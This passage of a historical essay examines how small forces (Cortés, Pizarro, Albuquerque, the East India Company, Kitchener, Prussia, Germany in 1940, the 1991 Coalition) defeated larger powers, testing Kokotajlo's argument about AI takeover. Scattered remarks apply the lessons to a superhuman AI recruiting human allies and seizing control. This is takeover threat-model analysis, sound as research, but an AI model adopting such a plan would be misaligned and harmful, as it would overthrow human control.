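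Writers also disagree about which equipment mattered most. The historian Matthew Restall credits the long steel sword rather than guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, objects that he underrates mounted lancers, whom the defenders could not counter effectively. Kokotajlo, after reading Prescott, put horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. In his talk he said that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

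If the gap was as wide as Townsend thinks, the conquests are weak evidence that a slight advantage is enough to win. They would still show that a small group can win with an advantage in only a few areas. Cortés's men were hard to beat on open ground, but in Tenochtitlan they depended on the Mexica for food.

The Spaniards' opponents learned quickly. The Mexica made extra-long spears to bring down riders, zigzagged their canoes to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither powder nor the skill to fire it. Covey, in Dyck's summary, gives examples of Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But neither the Mexica nor the Incas could build up a stock of horses, steel and powder in the few years they had.

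News travelled slowly as well. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record Cortés's men, horses and boats, so the Aztecs had information about the force in front of them, but they had no way to find out where the Spaniards came from or how many more might follow. Educated Europeans, by contrast, could read printed reports about the Americas, and Aztec treasures were on show in Brussels a year before Tenochtitlan fell. Governments today would hear of an attack on another country within minutes, so an AI could not count on the ignorance that helped Pizarro.

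### Whether the Spaniards directed the war

Restall and other historians question whether this was a Spanish conquest at all. According to HistoryNet's review of his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among native peoples that he had partly caused, rather than engineering a victory. Restall now dislikes even the phrase "native allies", which he once used, because it makes the Spaniards the main party when local leaders often created the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another historian in Dyck's review, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war.

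Tlaxcala had its own aims in helping Cortés. It wanted to destroy an old enemy, and it supplied food, refuge and local knowledge as well as tens of thousands of warriors. Carballo explains that a victorious city-state in the region normally took tribute and left its subjects to run their own affairs. Tlaxcala's leaders therefore had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They misjudged the Spanish, but Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century.

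The boats show how the Spaniards and native people divided the work. Cortés wanted 13 brigantines, small sailing ships that could carry guns, to control the lake around Tenochtitlan. A Spanish shipbuilder directed the construction in Tlaxcala. In February 1521 some 30,000 native people gathered to carry the parts over the mountains to Texcoco. About 40,000 labourers then spent seven weeks digging a canal almost three kilometres long to float the ships to the lake. *Masters of the Land* concludes that native people, not the Spaniards, were the real masters of this operation.

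Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without their allies, but she thinks Spanish technology held the alliance together. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. After his expulsion from Tenochtitlan, he attacked unfriendly towns and spared those that submitted. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more arrived early in 1521. Each sign of new strength persuaded more towns to join him. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, and many of the allies left. Most accounts say they returned because a prophecy that the Mexica would win within eight days had failed. Townsend notes that in Cortés's own account, they came back just after another ship delivered powder and crossbows.

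Some of her evidence comes from Cortés's letters, which she distrusts on Moctezuma's arrest. Cortés had good reason to tell his king that towns submitted out of respect for Spanish power. The dates of the ships are harder to dismiss, and it makes sense that local leaders would hesitate to back a few hundred strangers until they saw that more could come.

Until August 1521 the Spaniards were therefore one member of a coalition. They couldn't have won alone, but no other member could have replaced them. They had much more control afterwards, when they broke agreements with their former partners and sent native armies against other peoples. Carballo describes Tlaxcalans serving in later Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

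The same pattern appeared in Guatemala, where the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spaniards defeat a rival people in 1524 and then rebelled against the Spaniards. By then the Spaniards could bring in soldiers from Mexico, while the Kaqchikel, like Manco Inca when he besieged Cusco, had no outside source of help. A local power that wanted to use the Spaniards against its neighbours had to allow for reinforcements that it couldn't see or stop.

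### What took the time

Most of the 28 months between Cortés's landing and the fall of Tenochtitlan passed before the siege:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Marching inland, fighting and finding allies | 22 April to 8 November 1519 | 6½ months |
| Inside Tenochtitlan, as guests and then captors | 8 November 1519 to 30 June 1520 | Almost 8 months |
| Regrouping in Tlaxcala and winning over nearby towns | 30 June to 26 December 1520 | 6 months |
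| Isolating the capital and launching the boats | 26 December 1520 to 26 May 1521 | 5 months |
| Siege | 26 May to 13 August 1521 | 11 weeks |

The festival massacre undid whatever Cortés had gained in his first eight months in the city. An attacker who avoided such blunders, as a superhuman AI presumably would, might have won sooner.

Other delays had physical causes. The labourers needed seven weeks to dig the canal no matter how good the plan was, and the besiegers had to wait for hunger and disease to wear down the defenders. Reinforcements took even longer. Cortés sent a ship to Spain in July 1519 to report what he had found, and the first supply ships sent in response arrived about a year later.

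Cortés's success in recruiting allies depended partly on physical events. The people of Xochimilco and some of the Otomi joined him only after several days of fighting around the lake had shown how well supplied the Spaniards were. He could not have persuaded them much earlier, because they were waiting for evidence that he would win. Recruiting allies is central to Kokotajlo's account of conquest as diplomacy, and it looks like the part of conquest that superior intelligence would speed up most. An AI that needed human allies could contact all of them at once, but it might still have to wait while they watched how its first moves turned out.

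Pizarro avoided much of this delay at first because the Inca state was so centralised. He captured the emperor, Atahualpa, in one afternoon, and the armies obeyed Atahualpa's orders, so Pizarro did not have to win over each province separately. Even so, he took another year to reach Cusco, including eight months at Cajamarca waiting for ransom and reinforcements.

Ruling through an Inca in Spanish hands stopped working once Andeans no longer obeyed him. Manco's revolt forced the Spaniards to fight for a capital they had held for more than two years. They then fought each other, and the remaining Inca state survived for another 35 years. Once the viceroy Francisco de Toledo had decided to end Inca independence, the final campaign of 1572 took only a few months.

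## Portuguese and British power in Asia

In Asia, Europeans faced large states that had guns and whose people had already been exposed to the same diseases. For two and a half centuries, Europeans conquered little of the mainland. Portugal took a handful of ports from which its ships could tax other people's trade. It held most of them within a decade and expanded little after that. The English East India Company also began with ports, but after 1757 it used the taxes of one rich province to conquer most of India over about ninety years.

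### Albuquerque's ports

Vasco da Gama opened the sea route from Portugal to India in 1498. Until then, pepper and other Asian spices had reached Europe mainly through Muslim merchants, by way of the Red Sea or the Persian Gulf. King Manuel of Portugal wanted to cut these merchants out by capturing Aden, Hormuz and Malacca, which stood near straits their ships had to use. Afonso de Albuquerque, who left Lisbon in 1506 and became governor of Portuguese India in 1509, added Goa to these targets.

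| Port | Position | Albuquerque's attempts | Portugal lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | Entrance to the Persian Gulf | Attacked in 1507, abandoned in 1508, taken in 1515 | 1622, to Persia and the English |
| Goa | West coast of India | Taken and lost in early 1510, retaken that November | 1961, to India |
| Malacca | Strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea | Taken in August 1511 | 1641, to the Dutch |
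| Aden | Entrance to the Red Sea | Repulsed in March 1513 | Never securely held |

Albuquerque attacked Hormuz in 1507 with six ships and 460 men. Traditional figures put the defenders at 400 vessels and 30,000 men, and the Portuguese losses at 11 wounded. He forced the king of Hormuz to pay tribute and began a fort, but several of his captains deserted with their ships and he had to leave before finishing it. He returned with a larger fleet in 1515 and took control without a battle.

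Goa belonged to the sultan of Bijapur, who was at war with the Hindu empire of Vijayanagara. Timoji, a privateer with ties to Vijayanagara, suggested the attack and supplied 2,000 men. Albuquerque entered the city early in 1510, lost it to a much larger army within about three months, and stormed it again on 25 November. Bijapur's troops held a nearby fort for two more years.

The attack on Aden, with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 men from India's Malabar coast, failed in a day. The scaling ladders broke under the soldiers' weight, and the garrison drove off those who had got over the wall.

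Kokotajlo wrote that Albuquerque had completed the Portuguese plan by 1513, but the plan failed at Aden that year, and the Portuguese did not secure Hormuz until 1515, the year Albuquerque died. Kokotajlo had warned readers that he was no historian. He had guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there must have been a third such conqueror, and he found Albuquerque the same day. It was a good guess, but someone who looks for successful conquerors will tend to miss their failures.

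Much of Kokotajlo's case still holds after the correction. Albuquerque took three of the four ports in about five years with small forces, against opponents who had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo acknowledged that Albuquerque had more support from home than the Spaniards did, and that he wanted ports rather than the empires behind them.

### Guns, forts and passes

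Portuguese warships were strong enough to carry heavy cannon, which could damage an enemy from a distance. Many merchant ships in the western Indian Ocean had hulls made of planks sewn together with coconut fibre. These hulls could not withstand the recoil of heavy cannon or being hit by them. In February 1509, off Diu in north-western India, the Portuguese destroyed a fleet assembled by Egypt and its Indian allies. Nobody sent a comparable fleet against them for almost thirty years.

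The forts gave warships somewhere to repair, take on food and wait out the monsoon. A few hundred men behind stone walls could hold off a far larger army for months, as long as ships could bring them relief.

The Portuguese turned this force into income by requiring merchants to obtain a pass, the *cartaz*, before sailing. It named the ship, its captain and its destination, banned certain cargoes, and often required the ship to call at a Portuguese port and pay customs duty. The pass itself cost little, and most of the money came from the duties. Patrols could seize any ship they caught without a pass, along with everything on board. This system let the Portuguese profit from a trade that they had far too few ships to carry themselves.

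Portugal's spice monopoly was never complete. Because Portugal did not control Aden, ships could still slip into the Red Sea, and by the 1560s Venice was again buying large amounts of pepper through Egypt. Aceh, a sultanate on Sumatra, sent pepper directly to the Red Sea. It also traded with Burma, Arakan and the Indian port of Masulipatnam, forming a network around the Bay of Bengal that was hostile to Portugal. By the early 1580s the network's growth was alarming Portuguese officials in Goa. Some of those officials also weakened the monopoly by trading for their own profit.

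### What Asian rulers tolerated

The political scientist J. C. Sharman draws nearly the opposite lesson from this period. European expansion was as much a story of "deference and subordination" as of domination, according to his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak* (quoted in Hare's review). He disputes the "military revolution" theory, which holds that constant war at home gave Europeans better weapons, tactics and governments, and that these won them empires abroad. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the expeditions sent overseas had none of the features that defined this revolution in Europe, and that small parties succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states.

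The English East India Company went to war in 1686 with the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India. Mughal forces besieged the Company in Bombay, and in 1690 it had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before it could resume trading. The Portuguese had been careful with the Mughals. From the 1570s they gave the emperor Akbar a free pass each year for one ship to sail to the Red Sea.

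Even strong forts did not always keep the Portuguese in control. The Omanis captured Mombasa, in East Africa, from them in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*.

But tolerance does not explain how the Portuguese held Malacca, which Aceh and the deposed sultan's family attacked repeatedly for more than a century, or Goa, which Bijapur besieged again with a huge army in 1570 and 1571 and failed to take. Sharman's argument works better for the interior than for the coast. The great land empires drew most of their revenue from farmers, so a Portuguese tax on shipping cost them little, while building a navy to end it would have been expensive. Those rulers would have had a much stronger reason to fight if the Portuguese had threatened their farmland.

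Kokotajlo and Sharman are therefore partly answering different questions. A small force with an advantage at sea could seize a port in weeks and hold it for a century or more. But it did not gain decisive control over the region, because it could not govern the inland states or stop them from growing stronger.

### From Plassey to the tax grant

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Its shareholders elected directors in London, who employed merchants, and later soldiers, at fortified settlements in Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. The Mughal empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and provincial governors became rulers in all but name. The military historian Kaushik Roy argues in *American War of Independence and British Imperialism in South Asia* that the Company's rise depended on defeating France as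 well as the Indian powers.

Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta in 1756 after a dispute over its fortifications. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it early the next year and conspired with the nawab's general Mir Jafar and Bengal's leading bankers. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against some 50,000. Mir Jafar's troops stood aside, the rest of the nawab's army fled the same day, and Clive made Mir Jafar nawab. The historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle" (quoted in Roy 2010, *Rethinking the Origins of British India*).

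Plassey gave the Company money and a nawab who depended on its soldiers, but the Company did not yet govern Bengal. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who tried to recover control of the province's taxes and built an army of his own. By the end of 1764 the Company had defeated him and his allies, the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa.

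Mir Jafar had invited the Company in, and for several years it could still be seen as a hired protector with too much influence. That view was no longer plausible once Mir Kasim had tried to rule without the Company and failed. The takeover of Bengal therefore took seven or eight years from the battle of Plassey, which was itself over within a day.

### How taxes paid for conquest

The grant of 1765 did not bring immediate riches. A famine in 1770 killed more than a million people and reversed some of the early gains in revenue. Local landlords collected the land tax, and many paid late or not at all, as they had under the nawabs.

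The Company solved this by making the landlords' land easy to sell. Its courts recognised landlords as owners, which made their estates more valuable and easier to borrow against, but the Company could auction the estate of any landlord who failed to pay their tax. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 made this the general rule. Roy estimates that 25 years after the takeover, Bengal's revenue had risen to more than £5 million, from around £2 million under the last nawabs. The increase came from the Company taking a larger share from the landlords, not from the land producing more.

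In 1796 and 1797 the Company spent 81% of the revenue of Bengal, Bombay and Madras on its military. It recruited mainly Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, many of them from farming families on the Ganges plain, and put them under a small number of European officers. By the early nineteenth century it rewarded long service with land or pensions. In Madras, a soldier qualified for half pay after 22 years.

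Taxes didn't cover the cost of the wars, so the Company borrowed, relying partly on future revenue from the land it hoped to conquer to repay the debt. Its interest-bearing debt rose from 120% of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809. It raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India, even though credit cost about half as much in England.

The Company's victories brought it money through annexation or treaties of protection. Under such treaties, the rulers of Awadh, a rich state up the Ganges from Bengal, paid the Company to station troops there for their defence. By the late 1780s these payments were taking about three-quarters of Awadh's revenue, leaving little for an army of its own that could have replaced the Company's troops. In 1801 the Company took around half of Awadh's territory in place of the payments.

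Roy's estimates show how the balance shifted:

| Year | Company revenue | Combined revenue of Indian states |
|---|---|---|
| 1764 | £3 million | No estimate |
| 1800 | £8 million | £14–21 million |
| 1818 | £13 million | No estimate |
| 1853 | £21 million | £13 million |

The cycle was powerful but slow. From 1764 to 1818 the Company's revenue grew by just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Much of that growth came from adding territory rather than collecting more from each province. In 1800 the Indian states together still collected about twice as much revenue as the Company, and it would probably have lost a long war against all of them, but it never had to fight one.

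### Why Indian states with European methods lost

The Company's rivals copied its army quickly. Mysore under Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, the Maratha ruler Mahadaji Sindhia and Ranjit Singh of Punjab all hired European officers. Mysore also made cast-iron cannon under European supervision. The Company's soldiers were mostly Indian too, so by the late eighteenth century opposing armies often had similar weapons and training. Roy concludes that the armies' results in battle were growing further apart even as their military knowledge became more alike.

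His own explanation begins with money. In 1795 the Company collected about £52 per square mile in Bengal. The peshwa, the chief minister who headed the Maratha states, collected about £33 in 1800, and Mysore yielded about £14 in 1799. The Ganges floodplain was more fertile than the dry interior, and its rivers made transport and government easier. In the 1760s interest and repayments took about a third of the peshwa's net income. The Company's debt payments were falling from nearly 20% of revenue to 12% by the time of its last war with the Marathas.

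The nawabs of Bengal had the same fertile land and could not defend it, so land can't fully explain the Company's success. Roy thinks the main difference was how rulers dealt with the landlords and commanders beneath them. Indian rulers commonly paid commanders with rights to land or taxes. This saved cash at the start of a war but left the ruler with less revenue for the next one, so long conflicts weakened central control. The Company paid its soldiers directly and kept them under a single chain of command.

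Commanders who brought their own troops also had good reason to protect them. If one contingent thought the battle was lost and went home, others tended to follow. The Marathas relied increasingly on irregular horsemen called Pindaris, who owned their horses and received no compensation if they lost them. They were useful for raiding but not against disciplined infantry. Benoît de Boigne, who had built Sindhia's European-style brigades, left in 1795, and many of the foreign officers did not trust his successor.

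Political division also helped the Company. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* lists the feud between two leading Maratha families, Holkar and Sindhia, among the traditional reasons for the Company's success. In Punjab, Ranjit Singh united the Sikh clans and built a modern army, but after he died in 1839 factions turned on each other. The Sikh army still came close to beating the British at Ferozeshah in December 1845. The Company annexed Punjab in 1849, after a second war.

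Mysore had a strong ruler, modern guns and revenue that more than tripled between 1770 and 1792. It still lost after the Marathas and the ruler of Hyderabad joined the East India Company against Mysore's ruler, Tipu, in 1790. Division between Indian states mattered more in this case than division within Mysore.

Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, studied the negotiations before that war and concluded that the Company's allies were not short-sighted about the danger it posed. Pitt's India Act of 1784 had limited the Company's freedom to start unprovoked wars. In an earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest* (2010), Oak and Swamy argued that the Company could not have succeeded unless other rulers had found its promises fairly credible. The Act may therefore have made conquest easier by making the Company look like a safer partner than Tipu. Within thirty years the Company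 had taken much of the Marathas' land as well.

Sharman suggests that imitating European armies could itself be harmful, and that opponents who kept to irregular warfare often gave Europeans more trouble. Roy's account offers some support for this. The early Maratha cavalry could reportedly ride for days on a few handfuls of millet, while the larger armies of later decades depended on slow bullock trains and sometimes went into battle starving. But the Pindaris also fought as irregulars, and the Company crushed them in 1817–18.

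Of these explanations, finance best accounts for the Company's ability to survive defeat. The Company kept fighting after the Marathas forced one of its armies to surrender at Wadgaon in 1779 and Haidar Ali destroyed another force the following year. Tipu, by contrast, never recovered from losing half his territory in 1792. Political division explains why the Company's enemies did not combine while it was still weak enough to defeat. Sea power supported both advantages. The Company could ship Bengal rice to soldiers in Bombay, and it controlled nearly all the region's saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder.

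### What held back expansion

In 1818, sixty-one years after Plassey, the British defeated the Marathas, the last opponents with a realistic chance of driving them out of India. The Company was at war for more than twenty of those years, but some of its most important campaigns were short. The final war against Tipu, in 1799, took about three months, and the main campaigns against the Marathas in 1803 lasted less than five. As late as 1760 hardly anyone, British or Indian, expected the Company to rule the subcontinent, so it had no overall plan to follow.

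Distance slowed both the Portuguese and the British. Portuguese fleets left Lisbon in spring and reached India about six months later, and a ship that missed the right winds could lose a year. The monsoon also closed harbours on India's west coast every summer. After his expulsion from Goa in May 1510, Albuquerque had to wait in the river mouth until August before taking his ships out to sea.

The Company's letters from Calcutta to London took roughly as long, so an official who asked permission for a war might wait a year for the answer. The slow mail delayed reinforcements, but it also let ambitious governors start wars before anyone in London could forbid them. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, did so repeatedly.

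The Company's directors wanted dividends, which conquest often threatened. In 1773, eight years after gaining the right to collect Bengal's taxes, the Company needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government to avoid bankruptcy. For at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned territorial expansion as bad for a trading company. When Wellesley's wars increased the Company's debt, the directors pressed for his removal, and he left in 1805. His immediate successors made peace, and the Company did not fight the Marathas again until 1817. The Company already had a larger income and a better army than the Marathas, so the twelve-year pause was a decision made in London.

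Portugal's kings could also replace their commanders, as Manuel did in 1515 when he gave Albuquerque's post to a rival. Under any governor, Portugal could not have raised an army large enough to conquer Bijapur or Gujarat. It had only about a million people, many of those who sailed died of disease, and the survivors had to garrison forts from East Africa to the Spice Islands.

The Company overcame the shortage of Europeans by hiring Indians, so its power depended on their obedience. In 1857 most of the Bengal army rebelled, eight years after it helped conquer Punjab. The British needed more than a year to regain control, with the help of troops from Britain and new recruits from Punjab. In 1858 the Crown took over the government of India from the Company.

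## Industrial weapons, military reform and how quickly rivals copied them

At Plassey in 1757 both sides fought with muskets and cannon. By the end of the nineteenth century, European armies had machine guns, fast-firing rifles, steamships and railways, and could destroy a much larger force in a morning with few losses. The new weapons shortened battles more than campaigns, because an army still had to reach its enemy and bring its supplies. In Europe, where rivals had similar weapons, Prussia and later Germany won quickly through better organisation, and other states then copied them.

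### The reconquest of Sudan

In January 1885 the followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader who had rebelled against Egyptian rule in Sudan, captured Khartoum and killed the governor-general, Charles Gordon. The first steamers of a British relief force arrived two days later. Britain, which had occupied Egypt since 1882, left most of Sudan to the Mahdists for the next eleven years. In March 1896 it ordered the Egyptian army, under the British general Herbert Kitchener, to advance up the Nile.

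Churchill, who fought in the campaign as a young cavalry officer, wrote in *The River War*, his history of it, that "the Khalifa was conquered on the railway." The Khalifa was Abdullah, the Mahdi's successor as ruler, whose capital, Omdurman, stood across the river from Khartoum. Long stretches of rapids blocked the Nile, the obvious route there. In August 1896, once the water had finally risen high enough, 2,000 soldiers hauled the gunboats up one set of rapids with cables, taking an hour and a half to move each boat about a hundred yards. Later that month storms washed away more than twelve miles of railway, and 5,000 men spent a week repairing it. Kitchener took the northern province of Dongola in September, with nearly three times as many soldiers as the Mahdists had there.

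To avoid a great bend in the river, he then built a railway across 230 miles of desert from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed. Engineers in England had unanimously told him this was impossible in wartime. Each train had to carry its own water, which could take up a third of its capacity. Track-laying began in earnest on 8 May 1897 and reached Abu Hamed on 1 November, after a pause of more than two weeks while other troops captured the town. The builders laid 5,300 yards, or about three miles, on their best day, and even at that speed the whole desert line would have taken eleven weeks.

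Supplying the army was still difficult until the railway caught up with it. In December 1897 a box of biscuits from Cairo travelled more than 1,100 miles to the troops at Berber, in ten stages by train, boat and camel. When the line reached the Atbara river in July 1898, trains brought up three months' supplies in less than a week. The railway accounted for half the cost of the war.

On 2 September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers fought about 50,000 Mahdists outside Omdurman. The battle lasted five hours, and Kitchener, the British commander, entered the city that afternoon. Churchill counted 9,700 Mahdists killed and at least 10,000 wounded, against 482 killed and wounded on Kitchener's side. Fewer than fifty of Kitchener's men died, according to Oxford University Press's *Document*, an introduction to Churchill's account.

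The Khalifa's mistakes contributed to this result. His men charged artillery and machine guns across open ground in daylight. Two large forces attacked an exposed brigade one after the other, and by the end its soldiers had barely three rounds each. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if both attacks had come at once.

The Khalifa escaped into Kordofan, a dry region away from the river and the railway, where Kitchener's advantage shrank. In January 1899 a column of 1,600 men marched 125 miles from the Nile to capture him. They expected about 1,000 fighters, found signs of at least 8,000, and turned back because they could not carry enough water to wait. A force of about 7,000 gathered to attack him in October, but he had already moved on. Troops killed him in November after he marched back towards Omdurman.

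The campaign therefore took almost two and a half years to reach a battle that lasted five hours, and catching the defeated ruler took another fourteen months. Part of the delay was political, because London at first approved an advance only as far as Dongola, and Kitchener did not get permission to continue until December 1896. But the relief force of 1885 shows the risk of hurrying up the Nile without a finished railway.

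### The partition of Africa

The war in Sudan was part of the European conquest of Africa. Europeans controlled barely 20% of the continent in 1880, mostly along the coast, and over 90% by 1914, according to Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*. Only Liberia and Ethiopia, which had defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, remained independent. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed rules for recognising each other's coastal claims, but they often took years or decades to control the land they claimed.

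The historian Daniel Headrick argued in 1979 that technology explains the speed of these conquests, whatever the motives behind them. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of Headrick's article, describes how steamboats carried small forces deep inland, where breech-loading rifles and later the Maxim machine gun let them defeat much larger armies. Soldiers can reload breech-loaders much faster than muzzle-loaders because the cartridge goes in at the rear of the barrel.

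Steam also helped Britain against European rivals. In 1898 a French expedition of about 130 men reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after a two-year journey from the Atlantic. Kitchener arrived from Omdurman with gunboats and artillery after eleven days on the river. His route was far shorter, but he also had supplies and reinforcements behind him, while the French were short of ammunition and could not retreat. France gave up its claim without a fight.

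Disease had been a greater obstacle than distance. Malaria and other tropical diseases often killed more than half of the Europeans on early expeditions into the interior. Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building* credits quinine, which Europeans began taking to prevent malaria around 1850, with letting soldiers and officials move inland safely. William Cohen's *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) disputes this for the French empire. It found that the French used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century. Many of them died of malaria, but their empire kept growing because they used soldiers recruited in conquered territory to conquer more. In Cohen's account, European death rates fell because fewer Europeans were fighting and because living conditions improved after conquest.

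Cohen's finding weakens the claim that quinine made the partition possible, although quinine may have mattered more in British territories. The dates also suggest that technology was only part of the cause. Europeans had steamboats and quinine decades before 1880, while Hiram Maxim did not invent his gun until 1884. These tools made conquest easier, but competition between European governments better explains why so many of them began their conquests at about the same time. Local recruits did much of the fighting, as they had for the East India Company.

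### Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870

Prussia's advantage over Austria and France was mainly in organisation. After Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, reformers introduced universal military service and developed the general staff, a permanent group of officers who planned wars in peacetime. Helmuth von Moltke, who became its chief in 1857, made railways central to those plans. From 1860 the war minister, Albrecht von Roon, enlarged the army and lengthened its training.

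In 1866 Moltke used five railway lines to bring his troops towards the Austrian frontier, while Austria had only one line to its assembly area. The Prussians attacked in mid-June, defeated Austria's main army at Königgrätz on 3 July and agreed peace terms on 26 July. Their infantry also had breech-loading needle guns, which they could load while lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians could fire their muzzle-loaders.

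In 1870, France's Chassepot rifle had about twice the effective range of Prussia's needle gun, although Prussia had better artillery. But Prussia and its German allies brought more than 450,000 men to the frontier in less than three weeks. French reservists often had to cross the country to collect their equipment before joining their units, and many arrived late. France declared war on 19 July, and Emperor Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan on 2 September with about 100,000 men.

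The war continued after the Germans captured Napoleon III and one of France's main armies. The Inca armies had kept obeying Atahualpa while Pizarro held him captive, but two days after Napoleon's surrender, politicians in Paris declared a republic and began raising new armies. The Germans besieged the city until an armistice on 28 January 1871, almost five months after the surrender.

### Germany's defeat of France in 1940

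Germany formed its first armoured divisions in October 1935. It attacked France on 10 May 1940, eight months after France and Britain declared war. The Allies sent their best mobile troops into Belgium and the Netherlands, where they expected the main attack, but most German tanks came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The Germans crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies to the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June, the forty-fourth day of the attack.

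France alone had more tanks than Germany, and some French tanks had thicker armour and larger guns. But the Germans concentrated their tanks in divisions with infantry, artillery and engineers, supported by aircraft. German tanks usually had radios, so their commanders could change plans quickly. The French spread many of their tanks among slower infantry units, and their commander-in-chief had no radio at his headquarters.

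The plan was still a gamble, because German columns stretched back for many miles through the Ardennes and a prompt Allied air attack might have stopped them. German control of most of France ended in 1944, when Allied armies drove the Germans out. The campaign shows how quickly a better-organised attacker can defeat an army of similar strength, but one success is weak evidence about how often such a gamble would work.

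### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A US-led coalition spent the next five and a half months moving troops and supplies to the region. It began bombing on 17 January 1991, launched a ground attack on 24 February and stopped about 100 hours later. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts the Coalition's losses at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, a death rate less than a twentieth of Germany's in France in 1940. The best forecast published before the war overestimated casualties by a factor of three, and most overestimated them by a factor of more than ten.

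Including the bombing, the Coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991 took about six weeks, as did the German victory of 1940. It looks far faster only if the ground attack alone is counted. The Coalition also had the smaller aim of freeing Kuwait. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq until 2003, when an American-led invasion captured Baghdad in three weeks. The occupying armies then faced years of insurgency.

Separating preparation from fighting gives the following times:

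| War | Preparation | Fighting | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1896–99 | Almost 2½ years of advance, railway building and smaller battles | 5 hours at Omdurman | 14 months until the Khalifa's death |
| Prussia against Austria, 1866 | About 6 years from the start of Roon's reforms | About 6 weeks | Formal peace in August |
| Prussia against France, 1870–71 | About 10 years from the same reforms | 6½ weeks to the emperor's surrender | Almost 5 months until the armistice |
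| Germany against France, 1940 | 4½ years from the first armoured divisions | 6 weeks | An occupation that lasted until 1944 |
| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | 5½ months of deployment and more than 5 weeks of bombing | 100 hours on the ground | Saddam Hussein's rule until 2003 |

Prussia's reformers did not begin with these exact wars in mind, so their preparation would be shorter if we counted it more strictly. The Coalition's preparation would be far longer if we included the decades the United States spent developing its weapons and training its soldiers.

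### Technology or skill

Biddle, a political scientist, questioned whether technology explained why the Coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War, as many writers had claimed. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing, and some of Iraq's best divisions fought back. US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the US Army lost of its newest model. In exercises in California, American units with that newest model usually lost to highly trained American troops playing an enemy with older Soviet tanks.

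Greater skill does not fully explain the Coalition's low death rate either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against Italy in 1941 were also much more skilled than their opponents, yet each had a death rate at least ten times as high. Biddle argued that skill and advanced weapons multiplied each other's effects, because an army's mistakes did it much more harm when its opponent had advanced weapons.

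He tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February 1991 and named after a line on the map. In a sandstorm, an American unit with 9 tanks and 12 other armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions without stopping American shells. Their forward observers had also failed to warn them of the attack, so many crews were probably outside their tanks when it began.

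Researchers had reconstructed the battle in such detail that they could run it again on a computer with different conditions. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and can find a tank through blowing sand, and their control of the air had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles. The simulations varied these advantages and the two Iraqi mistakes:

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
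|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but dig in badly | About 2 |
| No thermal sights; Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| No thermal sights; Iraqis receive a warning but dig in badly | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air; Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
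| Both American advantages and both Iraqi mistakes, but a badly spaced American attack | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite their better technology. When the Americans had all their technology, one Iraqi mistake was enough to cause a one-sided Iraqi defeat. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference when both sides are skilled.

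These simulations covered one battle in an open desert, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Daryl Press, another political scientist, replied that either the Coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough alone. Biddle was also explaining why the Coalition's losses were so low, not why it won. With its numbers and control of the air, the Coalition would probably have beaten a more competent Iraqi army too, though it might have taken longer and lost far more people.

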